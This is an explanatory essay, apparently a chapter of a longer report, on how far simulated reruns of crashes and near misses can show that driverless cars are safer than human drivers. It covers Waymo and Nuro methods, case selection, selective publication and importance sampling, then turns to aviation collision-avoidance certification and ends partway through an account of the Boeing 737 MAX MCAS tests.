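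This is why some researchers still prefer replay. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses reactive traffic for training but replay for testing, because otherwise the score would mix the tested car's performance with the accuracy of the traffic model. *DriveE2E* (2025) also cites replay's realism and repeatability, but acknowledges that the other cars cannot react. These are good reasons to use replay when two versions of the software both stay close to the recorded path, but they do not help with the plastic bag example, which depends on how the driver behind would have reacted.

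### How Waymo simulated its takeovers

Waymo's 2020 road-safety report first replayed other road users' recorded movements, and modelled human reactions only where the replay produced a collision. Schwall and colleagues gave the software the car's position, speed and acceleration from just before the human driver took over, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated the next few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of any other road user. If it did, and that road user would probably have responded, they replaced the recorded movements with a model of how people avoid collisions and checked again.

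More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, and 27 did, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers. The simulation used the human model only after an overlap, so the model could remove a collision but never add one. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless reruns might have been collisions in reality, for example if another driver had been distracted at the critical moment. If one in a thousand had been, the number of simulated contacts would roughly double.

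The model also gave a single response to each situation, and sometimes the result depended on one assumption about one person. In one case, a car driving in the wrong lane late at night came towards a Waymo. In the simulation, the Waymo braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the other driver, who seemed badly impaired or tired, would have done nothing to avoid the crash. This assumption was reasonable and counted against Waymo, but a late swerve might have turned one of the eight most severe events in the data into a near miss.

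### Many possible reactions

*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method, developed at the American automated-driving company Nuro, that simulates many possible responses instead of one. The method identifies who started the conflict and when the other person could first have noticed it. It then simulates responses that differ mainly in reaction time and weights each by its probability.

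To judge severity, the framework calculates how much each car's velocity changes in the impact. For two cars of equal mass that stick together, this is half the difference in their speeds. A change of less than 6 mph counts as damage only, 6 to 20 mph as an injury, and more than 20 mph as something worse. For the plastic-bag log, the results would be:

| Reaction of the driver behind | Speed difference at impact | Change in each car's velocity | Outcome |
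|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes after 1 s | no impact | none | no collision |
| Brakes after 1.8 s | 9 mph | 5 mph | damage |
| Brakes after 2.5 s | 21 mph | 11 mph | injury |
| Never brakes (log replay) | 25 mph | 12 mph | injury |

Suppose 85% of drivers react after 1 second, 10% after 1.8 seconds and 5% after 2.5 seconds. The takeover then counts as 0.10 of a damage-only collision and 0.05 of an injury collision. Adding these fractions over many conflicts gives an expected number of collisions, even if each conflict alone would probably not have caused one.

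Roy-Singh and colleagues tested the framework on 82 reconstructed events from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. It predicted 17.15 collisions, and 17 had occurred. The totals differ by only about 1% because two larger errors nearly cancelled out. The framework predicted 12.6 collisions in the 17 events that had ended in one, and 4.56 in the 65 that had not.

Some of this is to be expected, because the framework predicts what a range of drivers would do, and drivers who crashed were probably slower to react than most. But the total is then right only if the sample contains the right mix of crashes and near misses, and the researchers chose the mix. They had found 33 collisions and 497 near misses in the database. If the framework's average predictions for the chosen events held for all of these, it would predict about 59 collisions. The near misses they left out may have been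 less dangerous, but the 1% figure is little evidence of how accurate the framework would be on the full set.

In a second set of scenes, from dashboard cameras, the framework predicted 79 collisions, but 131 had occurred. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to the sample, which contained far more crashes than near misses. The reconstructions were also less reliable, and the simulator reproduced 17% of the dashboard scenes poorly.

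The injury model adds further uncertainty. When a car hits a pedestrian, the framework classifies the impact by contact speed, with a single class for 5 to 15 mph. The 14 mph that Waymo gave for the human driver in Santa Monica would fall in the same class as an impact at 5.5 mph, which would do far less harm. Schwall and colleagues' simulations ended at the first impact, so they missed any worse collision that followed. In the police data they checked for similar roads, a later impact was more severe than the first impact between vehicles in 5% of fatal collisions.

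Nuro also applied the framework to 250,000 miles of replayed driving. Replay can make other drivers look unrealistically aggressive, for example when a recorded car changes lanes into a space that the simulated car now occupies. The researchers accept some exaggerated risks because they want to find faults. However, they use 376 conflicts from these replays to show that the software did at least as well as the human model about 96% of the time. That comparison is reliable only if the conflicts resemble those the software will meet on the road.

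### Convincing video of the wrong event

Driving world models, the learned video simulators that left out the red car, can produce fluent footage with the wrong events in it. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 186 cases three times in CARLA, a conventional driving simulator:

- The first run recorded an event, such as a car emerging from a side street, while the filming car followed its original path.
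- The second repeated the event while the filming car accelerated, slowed down or stopped, which gave the true counterfactual.
- The third used the filming car's new movement but left out the event.

The researchers then gave two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, the opening 1.5 seconds and the filming car's new movement, and had them generate the next second. Their main measure, the recovered fraction, shows whether the result looks more like the second run or the third. If Δ is a video's similarity to the true counterfactual minus its similarity to the event-free run, then

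recovered fraction = (Δ(prediction) − Δ(event-free run)) / (Δ(true counterfactual) − Δ(event-free run)).

A score of 1 means the video matches the true counterfactual, 0 means it matches the run with no event, and 0.5 means it is equally close to both. The models' overall scores were between 0.24 and 0.38, so their videos were closer to the run with no event. Typically, the car in the side street did not appear. When a car should have cut in ahead, Vista removed it and DrivingWorld left it in its own lane.

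The models could hardly have done better, because the opening footage gave no sign of what was about to happen. So the researchers took footage of the event, shifted it to the new viewpoint, and had the same models fill in the gaps. The scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. A second measure, LPIPS, compares the images area by area, and a lower value means a closer match to the true counterfactual. It fell from 0.42 to 0.17 for Vista and from 0.29 to 0.21 for DrivingWorld.

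The recovered fraction is not enough by itself to show that a simulation is faithful. In a simpler version of the method, footage of a similar event from a different case scored 0.62 to 0.64 on one version of the measure, almost as high as footage from the right case. The mismatch did show up in LPIPS, which was about 0.56. This matters because an investigator who asks whether a particular car would have hit someone cannot use a video of another car doing something similar.

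The test may be unfairly difficult for the models because they had not trained on CARLA's graphics. The improved method also shares the main weakness of log replay. It keeps the recorded event even if the people in it would have reacted to the filming car's new movement. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped keeps walking.

*Cam2Sim* found that realistic images matter to software that drives by camera. But they are not evidence that the simulator has predicted the right event, or that the simulated people react as the real people would have.

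### Making simulated drivers react like real ones

Real drivers usually brake or swerve before a crash, but simulated drivers often don't. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that two existing crash generators mostly had the other car accelerate into the conflict. Their system, CrashSim, starts with an ordinary traffic scene, picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a collision, and looks up a similar crash in a library of real ones. It then adjusts the generated vehicle's movements and timing to more closely match the real crash.

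The researchers divided each crash into four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, responding to the emergency, and colliding. The emergency response took up 32% of the sequence in real crashes, 22% in CrashSim, and 12% in CrashSim without its library of real crashes. The library closed half of the gap, but simulated drivers still spent too little of the time trying to avoid the crash.

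These stages describe how the vehicles move. The risk awareness stage begins when distance, closing speed or time to collision crosses a threshold, so a driver looking at a phone can count as aware. Some of the improvement also comes from CrashSim's design, because it copies the stage timings of real crashes.

Peng and colleagues tested five driving programs on the generated crashes and found that the programs differed much more than in ordinary traffic, which makes the crashes useful for finding weaknesses. But they generated each crash around the original car's recorded path and kept the scenario fixed for every program. If the tested software brakes earlier than the original car did, the other driver still reacts to the original car's movements. The researchers name more reactive traffic as a next step.

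### When two results are close

How accurate a simulation needs to be depends on the claim, a principle also found in the credibility standards for safety cases. To show that the software would have braked for the plastic bag, the developer needs accurate sensor data and can ignore the car behind. To show that the car behind would have hit the braking car, the developer also needs a good model of its driver. To show that someone would have been hurt, the developer needs an injury model as well.

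A comparison between two drivers needs more accuracy when their results are close, but some errors matter much less because they affect both drivers. Suppose a van blocks the road. The software starts to brake 18 metres away and a simulated human 17 metres away. Both are travelling at 54 km/h and brake at 6 m/s². The software hits the van at 11 km/h and the human at 16 km/h. If the road is more slippery than the analyst assumed, and both can brake at only 5.5 m/s², the speeds rise to 19 and 22 km/h, but the software still does better.

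An error in the human's assumed reaction time changes only the human's simulated result. If the human reacts a tenth of a second sooner, braking starts 18.5 metres from the van and the impact speed is 6 km/h, which is better than the software's result. An analyst who reports 11 km/h for the software and 16 km/h for the human, without giving a range for the reaction time, has not shown which driver is better.

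This makes the Chandler comparison of 12 avoided collisions with 10 fragile. Waymo's Santa Monica comparison is less fragile because the gap is wider.

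## How does the choice of cases change the result?

A simulation that reproduces every case perfectly can still misestimate safety if the cases are unrepresentative. Suppose human drivers in a region have 1,000 crashes a year. A new automated system would avoid 80% of them, but it would also cause 300 new crashes a year in situations that humans handle safely, for example by stopping abruptly for a plastic bag. A developer who reruns the 1,000 human crashes finds that 200 still happen and reports an 80% reduction. As in the taxi example, the reruns leave out the harm that the system introduces. With the 300 new crashes included, there would be 500 crashes a year, so the true reduction is 50%.

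### Counting every situation

To estimate the net effect, the developer has to include every kind of situation and weight it by how often it occurs:

change in crashes per year = Σ *wᵢ*(*sᵢ* − *hᵢ*)

Here *wᵢ* is the number of times a year that situation *i* arises, *sᵢ* is the probability that the system crashes in it, and *hᵢ* is the probability that a human does. A sample of human crashes contains each situation in proportion to *wᵢhᵢ*. A situation in which humans almost never crash will rarely appear in the sample, however often the system crashes in it.

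The missing crashes can also come from ordinary situations. Suppose that humans and the software each misjudge one left turn in 1,000, at random and independently of each other. In a million turns, humans have 1,000 crashes. If the developer reruns those crashes, the software gets about 999 of the turns right, which looks like a 99.9% reduction even though the two are equally safe. This happens because the sample contains only turns that humans misjudged, and the software's mistakes are mostly on other turns. In reality the effect is smaller, because a short gap or a hidden car makes a turn harder for both, but it still favours the software. In their study of the Chandler crashes, Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that human crashes may not represent those of a widely deployed automated fleet, and they say the results are not a "comprehensive safety impact estimate".

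The weight given to each type of human crash also affects the result. If a system avoids 90% of rear-end crashes and 40% of pedestrian crashes, its score on a database with equal numbers of each is 65%. In a city where rear-end crashes are four times as common as pedestrian crashes, the correct figure is 80%. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) describes a way to correct for this. Researchers simulate a set of well-documented crashes with and without the system, then extrapolate to a whole region using official statistics, which are less detailed but cover the whole region. The correction cannot account for types of crash that are missing from both sources.

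### Where selection enters

The choice of cases is limited first by which crashes are recorded. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes crash records as sparse, noisy and under-reported. Detailed databases are even more selective. According to Olleja, the German database GIDAS reconstructs a crash only if someone was injured, so its cases are more severe than crashes in general.

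Researchers can avoid that bias by starting from recordings of everyday driving, but those contain few crashes. To create some, Olleja and two colleagues took rear-end near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of volunteer drivers, and ordinary braking filmed by drones over German motorways, and replaced the following driver with one who never responded. The resulting crashes were less severe than those in GIDAS. Two automatic braking systems avoided more of these artificial crashes than of the GIDAS ones, so a manufacturer could make the same system look better or worse by changing the source of the cases. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) is an attempt to fill the gap between mild and severe cases.

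More cases drop out because nobody can reconstruct them or because the system does not drive there, as happened to about a third of Chandler's fatal crashes. The choice of area also changes the mix of crashes. Scanlon and colleagues found that crossing-traffic crashes made up a larger share of fatal crashes in Chandler than in the rest of the Phoenix area, so software that is good at junctions would score better on Chandler's crashes than on the rest of the area's. A local sample suits a local service but is small. Using a national sample gives more cases, but they need reweighting.

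The human baseline also depends on the area. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe an automated service in San Francisco that began in parts of the city where human crash rates were below the citywide average. After its commercial launch, it moved into busier districts, and the human crash rate for the places where it drove rose to over 30% above the citywide average. Using the citywide rate throughout would have made the cars look too safe at first and too dangerous later.

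The analyst also chooses which outcome to measure. The robotaxi company Cruise claimed 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, 94% fewer in which its car was the primary contributor, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. All three figures describe the same driving, and a company that published only one could choose the 94%. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, also found problems with the human side of the comparison. The study behind the human figures may have counted some crashes twice, and it later switched to a higher crash rate for the whole of San Francisco, both of which would make the human drivers look worse.

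### Publishing only the good results

Even if every simulation is right, a company can mislead people by publishing only some of them. A company whose cars have 20 collisions in a year might simulate, for each one, what an attentive human would have done from the same position.

| Result of the simulation | Incidents | Average difference in impact speed | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human would have hit harder | 8 | 6 mph faster | yes |
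| No difference | 5 | none | no |
| Human would have hit less hard | 7 | 10 mph slower | no |

In all eight incidents that the public sees, the software hit at a lower speed than the human would have, by an average of 6 mph. Across all 20 incidents, the human's impact speed would have been 1.1 mph lower than the software's on average. An outside expert who checked the eight published simulations would find nothing wrong with them.

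If readers knew that the company had simulated the other 12, they could draw conclusions from its silence about them. Outsiders can use the crash reports that companies file with the federal regulator to count incidents, but not simulations. Waymo's figure for the Santa Monica collision would be more informative if the company also published the same model's results for every other pedestrian its cars have hit.

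Even the full set of 20 would bias a general claim, this time against the software, because it includes only collisions that the software had. It leaves out the times the software avoided a collision that a human would have had. The 20 simulations can support claims about those 20 collisions, but comparing the software with humans in general requires crash rates or a sample of all the conflicts its cars met.

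Selective publication is a familiar problem in AI research. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. *Rigor in AI* (2025) warns that researchers report negative results less often and may illustrate a model's abilities with unusually impressive examples.

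*Building Scientific Consensus*, a paper by Waymo researchers, points out that more data can make the problem worse because it allows more ways to divide up the results. If a company's cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, any one comparison would have a 2.5% chance of favouring the cars by a statistically significant margin at the usual threshold. Over 28 independent comparisons (by city, road type, time of day and so on), the chance of at least one such result is about 50%. The false result should fade as mileage grows, but this will show only if somebody repeats the analysis.

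### Testing dangerous cases more often

Testers can select cases without making the result misleading. Dangerous situations are so rare that a tester who simulated ordinary driving at random would spend nearly all the time on uneventful trips. With importance sampling, the tester simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur in ordinary driving, then corrects the results for the difference. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) is an early application to automated cars.

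Suppose another driver runs a red light in front of the car on one trip in 10,000. The software crashes in a tenth of those trips and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is one in 100,000 trips. A thousand random trips would probably include no red-light runner at all. The tester instead puts one into 500 of the 1,000 trips and sees about 50 crashes. Each of those 500 trips then gets a weight equal to its real frequency divided by its frequency in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000, which is correct. In general, if the situation *x* has probability *p*(*x*) on the road and *q*(*x*) in the test, the estimate from *n* trips is

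crash rate = (1/*n*) Σ [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × (1 if the car crashes, 0 if not).

The method works well if the tester knows which cases are dangerous. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains that a good test distribution has to cover every separate region where crashes are likely. If the tester leaves a region out, weighting the results cannot correct for the omission. If the tester includes it but rarely samples it, the estimate becomes unstable. In the example, each of the 500 ordinary trips has a weight of about 2, so a single crash on one of them would raise the estimated crash rate about 200-fold.

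### An independent test from October 2026

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, a University of Michigan-led group (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to test driving software without the developer's help. The paper describes two tests. The Behavioral Competency Test is like a driving exam, with set exercises such as responding to a car that cuts in. The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate by running the software on repeated laps through simulated traffic.

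In the traffic simulation, the drivers around the tested car normally behave as recorded drivers do, but each has a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle for a while. At every step, the program identifies the car that poses the greatest threat to the tested one. It multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre that car might make by the probability that the manoeuvre would cause a crash. It then makes the dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while all the other cars drive normally. At the end of a lap, the program multiplies the ratios of real to test probability for every step to get the lap's weight.

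*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. After about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town, the researchers estimated one crash per 332 miles, compared with about one per 333,000 miles for average human drivers in Michigan. They also found faults they had not been told to look for. For example, when another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, the software planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it.

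The result provides little evidence about commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not perform as well as systems such as Waymo's. The software is probably well over a year old, because an earlier version of the study (2025) already used it. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, which removed any errors it would have made in detecting them.

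### How much depends on assumed human errors

Nobody knows how often drivers overlook another vehicle, because most lapses end harmlessly and leave no record. Liu and colleagues start from a survey of the causes of American crashes, which attributes about 41% to failures of recognition, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. They then adjust the rate of each error until the simulated human drivers have roughly the right number of each type of crash. They assume that doubling the rate of an error doubles the crashes it causes, which they call "simplifying but necessary". This assumption holds only for small changes, so they repeat the adjustment in several rounds.

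After the adjustment, simulated humans crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data. The researchers had tuned the error rates to match crash statistics, so the close match mostly shows that the tuning worked, although they present it as confirmation that the simulation is realistic.

Different combinations of errors and reactions can produce the same number of human crashes. Suppose real drivers run 100 red lights per million miles and the people they meet fail to avoid a crash 3% of the time, which makes three crashes. If the simulated drivers fail only 1.5% of the time, tuning the simulation to match the human crash rate will set the number of red lights run at 200, which again makes three crashes. Software that fails to avoid a crash half the time would have 50 crashes on the real road but 100 in the simulation, even though the simulation matches the human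 crash rate.

An error of this size could not explain a thousandfold difference, so we can still conclude that this version of Autoware was far more dangerous than an average driver. But the same error would matter a great deal for software with a crash rate close to that of human drivers, where a regulator most needs an accurate answer.

The search for dangerous manoeuvres has a similar weakness. The program estimates how likely a manoeuvre is to cause a crash by using a model of a human driver in place of the tested software, so it makes situations that are dangerous for humans more frequent. A situation that confuses only the software still occurs at its natural rate, and a limited number of laps may miss it. The weights remain correct, but harm introduced by the software is again the hardest kind to find.

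### When selection exaggerates the danger

In the Behavioral Competency Test, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs where someone crossed the road away from a crossing. It collided in 71% of runs where an oncoming car strayed into its lane, and in 56% where another car turned left across its path. It would be wrong to report the first figure as showing that driverless software hits four out of five jaywalkers.

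The researchers chose difficult cases. They graded each one by how hard the car would have to brake, left out the trivial ones, and sampled most densely from the hardest, which demand braking that fewer than 1% of drivers showed in recorded events of that kind. The collision shares of the 14 exercises average 21%, but this figure reflects the researchers' selection as much as the software. Liu and colleagues say they do not use this test to estimate a crash rate. They use it to find out whether the software has a skill, and Autoware passed only six of the 14 exercises.

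A count of failures from an open-ended search has the same problem. Engineers who look for a week may find 40 ways to make a car crash, and in a month they may find 150, but the longer search doesn't make the car more dangerous.

Hand-picked cases can also reassure people too easily. The researchers tested a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software on a track, with a dummy car and a dummy child, and it passed all ten cases. A system that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. The researchers say the test demonstrates that the method works on real cars.

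### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a complete list of eligible cases. A company could announce that it will simulate every collision it has to report to the regulator, and then account for each one. Some records will be too poor to use, so the list should include the excluded cases and the reasons for excluding them. Readers can then work out how much the exclusions could change the result. If the company can simulate only 14 of its 20 collisions, and the software did at least as well as the human in nine of them, the total for all 20 must be between nine and 15. The extra work is mainly in reconstruction, because the company must put as much effort into dull or embarrassing cases as into those it wants to publicise.

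Preregistration prevents a company from choosing the cases, baseline or scoring rule after seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether evaluators decided beforehand on their criteria for including and excluding tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which studies how the software around a language model affects its measured safety, calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. OpenAI's preregistered forecast of how GPT-5.4 would behave is an exception.

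Before any accident happens, a company can commit to a procedure for simulating it, such as running a named version of its driver model with fixed settings on every injury collision and publishing the result within 60 days. It cannot preregister the simulation after the accident, because it has seen the logs. The procedure will not suit some collisions, such as one where the other road user moved in a way the model was never designed to handle. The company would then have to publish a result it thinks is wrong, or depart from its plan and explain why. Lawyers may also object to a promise to publish results that could help the other side in court.

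For crash rates, the Waymo researchers recommend publishing the human benchmark before the cars have driven many miles, so that experts can criticise it before anyone knows whom it will favour. They also want companies to choose the reporting period before the analysis. The choice involves a trade-off, because a period that covers only the current software may contain too few miles, while one that covers all driving includes versions no longer on the road.

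Analysts can also report results under several baselines instead of defending one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* recommends a specification curve, which shows the result under every reasonable combination of choices. This is useful because, in the paper's own results, changing the scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. With three human baselines, three outcome measures and two ways of weighting the cases, a company would publish 18 results. If the software does better in all 18, the choice of combination hardly matters, but if it does better in only ten, readers have to decide which baselines are relevant. The company can still quote the best result in a press release.

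All these remedies are stronger if outsiders can repeat the analysis. The federal crash reports do not include mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone. Waymo's *Safety Impact Data Hub Release Notes* (2025) describe downloads that help researchers reproduce the company's published comparisons, along with earlier versions of the data and explanations of changes in method. As of December 2025, the Waymo researchers knew of no other company that had shared both crash and mileage data for its driverless fleet. They call on rivals to do the same, which is good advice even though it serves Waymo's interests.

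Giving outsiders access also carries risks. Detailed location records could reveal where individual passengers went, and logs may contain trade secrets. Waymo reports its mileage as totals for small areas for this reason. Carmakers with nearly 70% of the American market have joined the government in studying driver-assistance systems. They share their data through an intermediary, the non-profit MITRE Corporation, under rules that protect each company's information. Neither arrangement gives outsiders what they need to rerun a simulation of a particular crash. A similar intermediary could hold the logs of every collision, pick some at random, and require the company to simulate those.

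## What has aviation learned from simulated evidence?

Since the early 1980s, researchers have simulated encounters between aircraft to certify TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If one comes dangerously close, TCAS gives the pilot an instruction, such as to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate their instructions so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends. ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, calls such devices airborne collision avoidance systems (ACAS), and ACAS X is a newer type.

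Mid-air collisions are so rare that researchers instead count near collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They take their cases from ordinary traffic, because a sample of accidents alone would not show any harm that a collision-avoidance device introduces.

### With and without the system

In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) tested a software update for the FAA, the American aviation regulator. They worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that had built a statistical model of American air traffic from nine months of radar data, covering 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters.

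Most of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's encounter models are Bayesian networks, according to its *em overview*. These networks record how the probability of each feature of an encounter depends on other features. A program can draw an altitude, then speeds that are common at that altitude, and so on until it has two complete flight paths. It runs the encounter once without TCAS and once with it, changing the paths only where a pilot responds to an instruction.

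Suppose researchers draw 100,000 encounters, and 100 of them end in a near collision without the system. With the system, 12 of those 100 still do. These 12 near collisions are unresolved. Another three encounters, which had passed safely before, now end in a near collision because an instruction sent a pilot the wrong way. These three are induced. The risk ratio is the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number without it:

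risk ratio = (12 + 3) / 100 = 0.15

A researcher who reran only the original 100 would report 0.12 and miss the induced cases. Even the full sample measures induced risk poorly, because three induced cases are consistent with a true average of about 0.6 to 9. Researchers therefore need very large samples or importance sampling.

Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 weighted encounters. Without TCAS, about three encounters in 1,000 would end in a near collision. When both aircraft carried the new version and both pilots obeyed it, the risk ratio (the probability of a near collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it) was 1.59%. Near collisions that TCAS failed to prevent made up 1.28 points of that, and those it induced made up 0.31. When one pilot ignored the instructions, the ratio rose to 9.61%, of which induced near collisions made up 4.27 points. TCAS was therefore much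 more likely to cause a near collision when only one pilot obeyed it than when both did.

The researchers also compared the new version with the old one, encounter by encounter. They counted the near collisions that only the new version would prevent and those that only the old version would prevent. The first count was larger in every combination of equipment and pilot response they tested. Comparing individual encounters is more informative than comparing the two overall risk ratios (9.85% and 9.61% when one pilot does not respond), because an update can lower the overall risk while making some safe encounters dangerous.

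### How the traffic model changes the result

Lincoln Laboratory had tested the old version, 7.0, on a model of European traffic. The table compares the risk ratios with the limits in Annex 10, ICAO's standard for these systems.

| Situation | American traffic | European traffic | Annex 10 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pilots respond | 1.6% | 2.0% | 4% |
| One pilot ignores the instructions | 9.9% | 23.1% | 32% |
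| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.5% | 23.1% | 18% |

Both columns of results are for the same software. It does worse in European traffic partly because the height of a climbing or descending aircraft is harder for TCAS to predict. Between 60% and 75% of the aircraft in the American model fly level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one.

In the last row, the same product would pass or fail depending on whose traffic the tester chose. ICAO avoids this by prescribing the encounters as well as the limits, so the 23.1% did not put TCAS in breach. Countries copy the standard into their own rules, as Bangladesh's Civil Aviation Authority did in *ANO10 Volume IV* (2024). The standard divides encounters by altitude, type of manoeuvre and how closely the aircraft would pass, and requires at least 500 random encounters for each combination, or more than a million for the risk ratio alone.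 After weighting, fewer than one in 50 would bring the aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically if nobody intervened, so the test gives the device many chances to make an encounter more dangerous.

The standard also requires a separate test of how well the device fits in with air traffic control, using encounters in which the aircraft mostly pass much further apart. Without that test, a designer could lower the risk ratio by making the device issue instructions to manoeuvre even when the risk of collision was slight.

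The limits are based on what TCAS 7.1 achieved, as ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) explains, rather than on an independent judgement of how much risk the public should accept. A new device that meets them is therefore roughly as good as the existing one. In the simulations that ICAO cites, the version of ACAS X for large airliners had about 20% fewer near collisions than TCAS 7.1 and fewer unnecessary alerts. ICAO adopted rules for this version in March 2022, according to its *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022).

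ACAS X chooses its instructions from a table of numbers that its designers optimised against a probabilistic model of air traffic. A system designed this way tends to do well on traffic drawn from a similar model, so tests on recorded traffic, or on another region's traffic, matter more for ACAS X than they did for TCAS.

A risk ratio leaves out how often encounters happen, so a low ratio does not mean that the sky is safe. The American model has one encounter every 61 flight hours, and the European model has one every 431. When only one aircraft has TCAS, the American model's risk ratio is about half the European model's, but its rate of near collisions per flight hour is about four times as high.

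### Pilots who do something else

The standard simulated pilot in Annex 10 waits five seconds after the first instruction and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Between 2001 and 2005, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, monitored real flights and found that an unexpectedly large number of pilots told to "adjust vertical speed", which meant climbing or descending more slowly, did the opposite. A simulation with the standard pilot could not have revealed this problem, because it assumes that pilots do what the designers intended. The new version of TCAS replaces that instruction with "level off".

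Simulation did reveal another fault. In early 2000, European researchers found in their models that TCAS sometimes failed to reverse an instruction when the other aircraft's movements had made it dangerous. The fault had not been corrected by July 2002, when a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS failed to make such a reversal. Espindle and colleagues describe the fault as a likely factor in the collision. Their study of the corrected software appeared seven years after the collision.

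Experts also disagreed about how dangerous the fault was. Eurocontrol estimated that 4.6% of such events would end in a near collision, assuming that the aircraft were equally likely to pass each other at any distance within certain limits. Lincoln Laboratory called the calculation "overly conservative" and used American radar data to argue that the assumption was wrong. Both organisations had access to enough data to argue from evidence.

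Using an average response rate can hide risk too. Londner and Moss, in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, warn that simulations may underestimate the danger in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond. Suppose pilots follow 90% of TCAS instructions overall, but only 45% in the most confusing tenth of encounters and 95% in the rest. Suppose also that 100 near collisions would happen without TCAS, half of them in the confusing tenth, and that following an instruction always prevents one. A simulation that used 90% throughout would predict 10 remaining near collisions, but there would actually be 30.

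Espindle and colleagues were uncertain how often pilots would respond, so they calculated the result for every response rate from 0% to 100%. The update was safer than the old version at every rate, so the FAA could choose between the two without knowing the true one. Londner and Moss recommend letting the rate vary with the type of encounter, which Espindle and colleagues did not do.

Their traffic model also contained only two aircraft at a time, so it could not show whether a pilot who levelled off to avoid one aircraft would get in the way of another. They tested this with 518 recorded encounters from the busy airspace around Boston. They managed to reproduce about a quarter of the recorded sequences in the simulator and reran them with both versions. The change in wording caused no new conflicts with a third aircraft. But with at most about 130 reruns, they could easily have missed a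 problem that arises once in a hundred encounters.

### Certification by analysis

Manufacturers also use simulation to replace some of a new aircraft's flight tests, a practice known as certification by analysis. Flight tests are expensive, and some are dangerous, such as tests of how an aircraft behaves close to a stall. American manufacturers can use analysis, testing or both to show that a large aircraft meets the rules, as NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains.

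The FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, accept calculations as evidence of an aircraft's performance and handling only if the manufacturer bases them on test results and they are as accurate as testing would be. A model can therefore reduce the number of flight tests but cannot replace them all.

If a manufacturer measures an aircraft's take-off distance at 60, 70 and 80 tonnes, and its model matches all three measurements to within 1%, the regulator has good reason to accept the model's figure for 75 tonnes. It has less reason to accept a figure for 95 tonnes, because the model might leave out something that matters only at higher weights. If the manufacturer redesigns the wing, the old measurements may not support the model at all.

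The FAA similarly lets manufacturers of aircraft seats use a computer model in place of some crash tests, provided they have first shown that the model reproduces the results of physical tests.

This standard is much harder to meet when the result depends on how a crew reacts to an emergency. A manufacturer can repeat a take-off until it is sure of the distance, but it can't easily test how a surprised crew would react, because test pilots usually know which failure to expect. The simulations for the Boeing 737 MAX and US Airways Flight 1549 both had this problem.

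### The 737 MAX simulator tests

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to counteract this. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS could act on a reading from just one of the aircraft's two such sensors.

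Boeing tested what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not by putting pilots in an engineering simulator and moving the stabiliser as far and as fast as MCAS could. The simulator reproduced the heavier control column, the turning trim wheel and the falling nose. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem quickly, counteract it without exceptional skill and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

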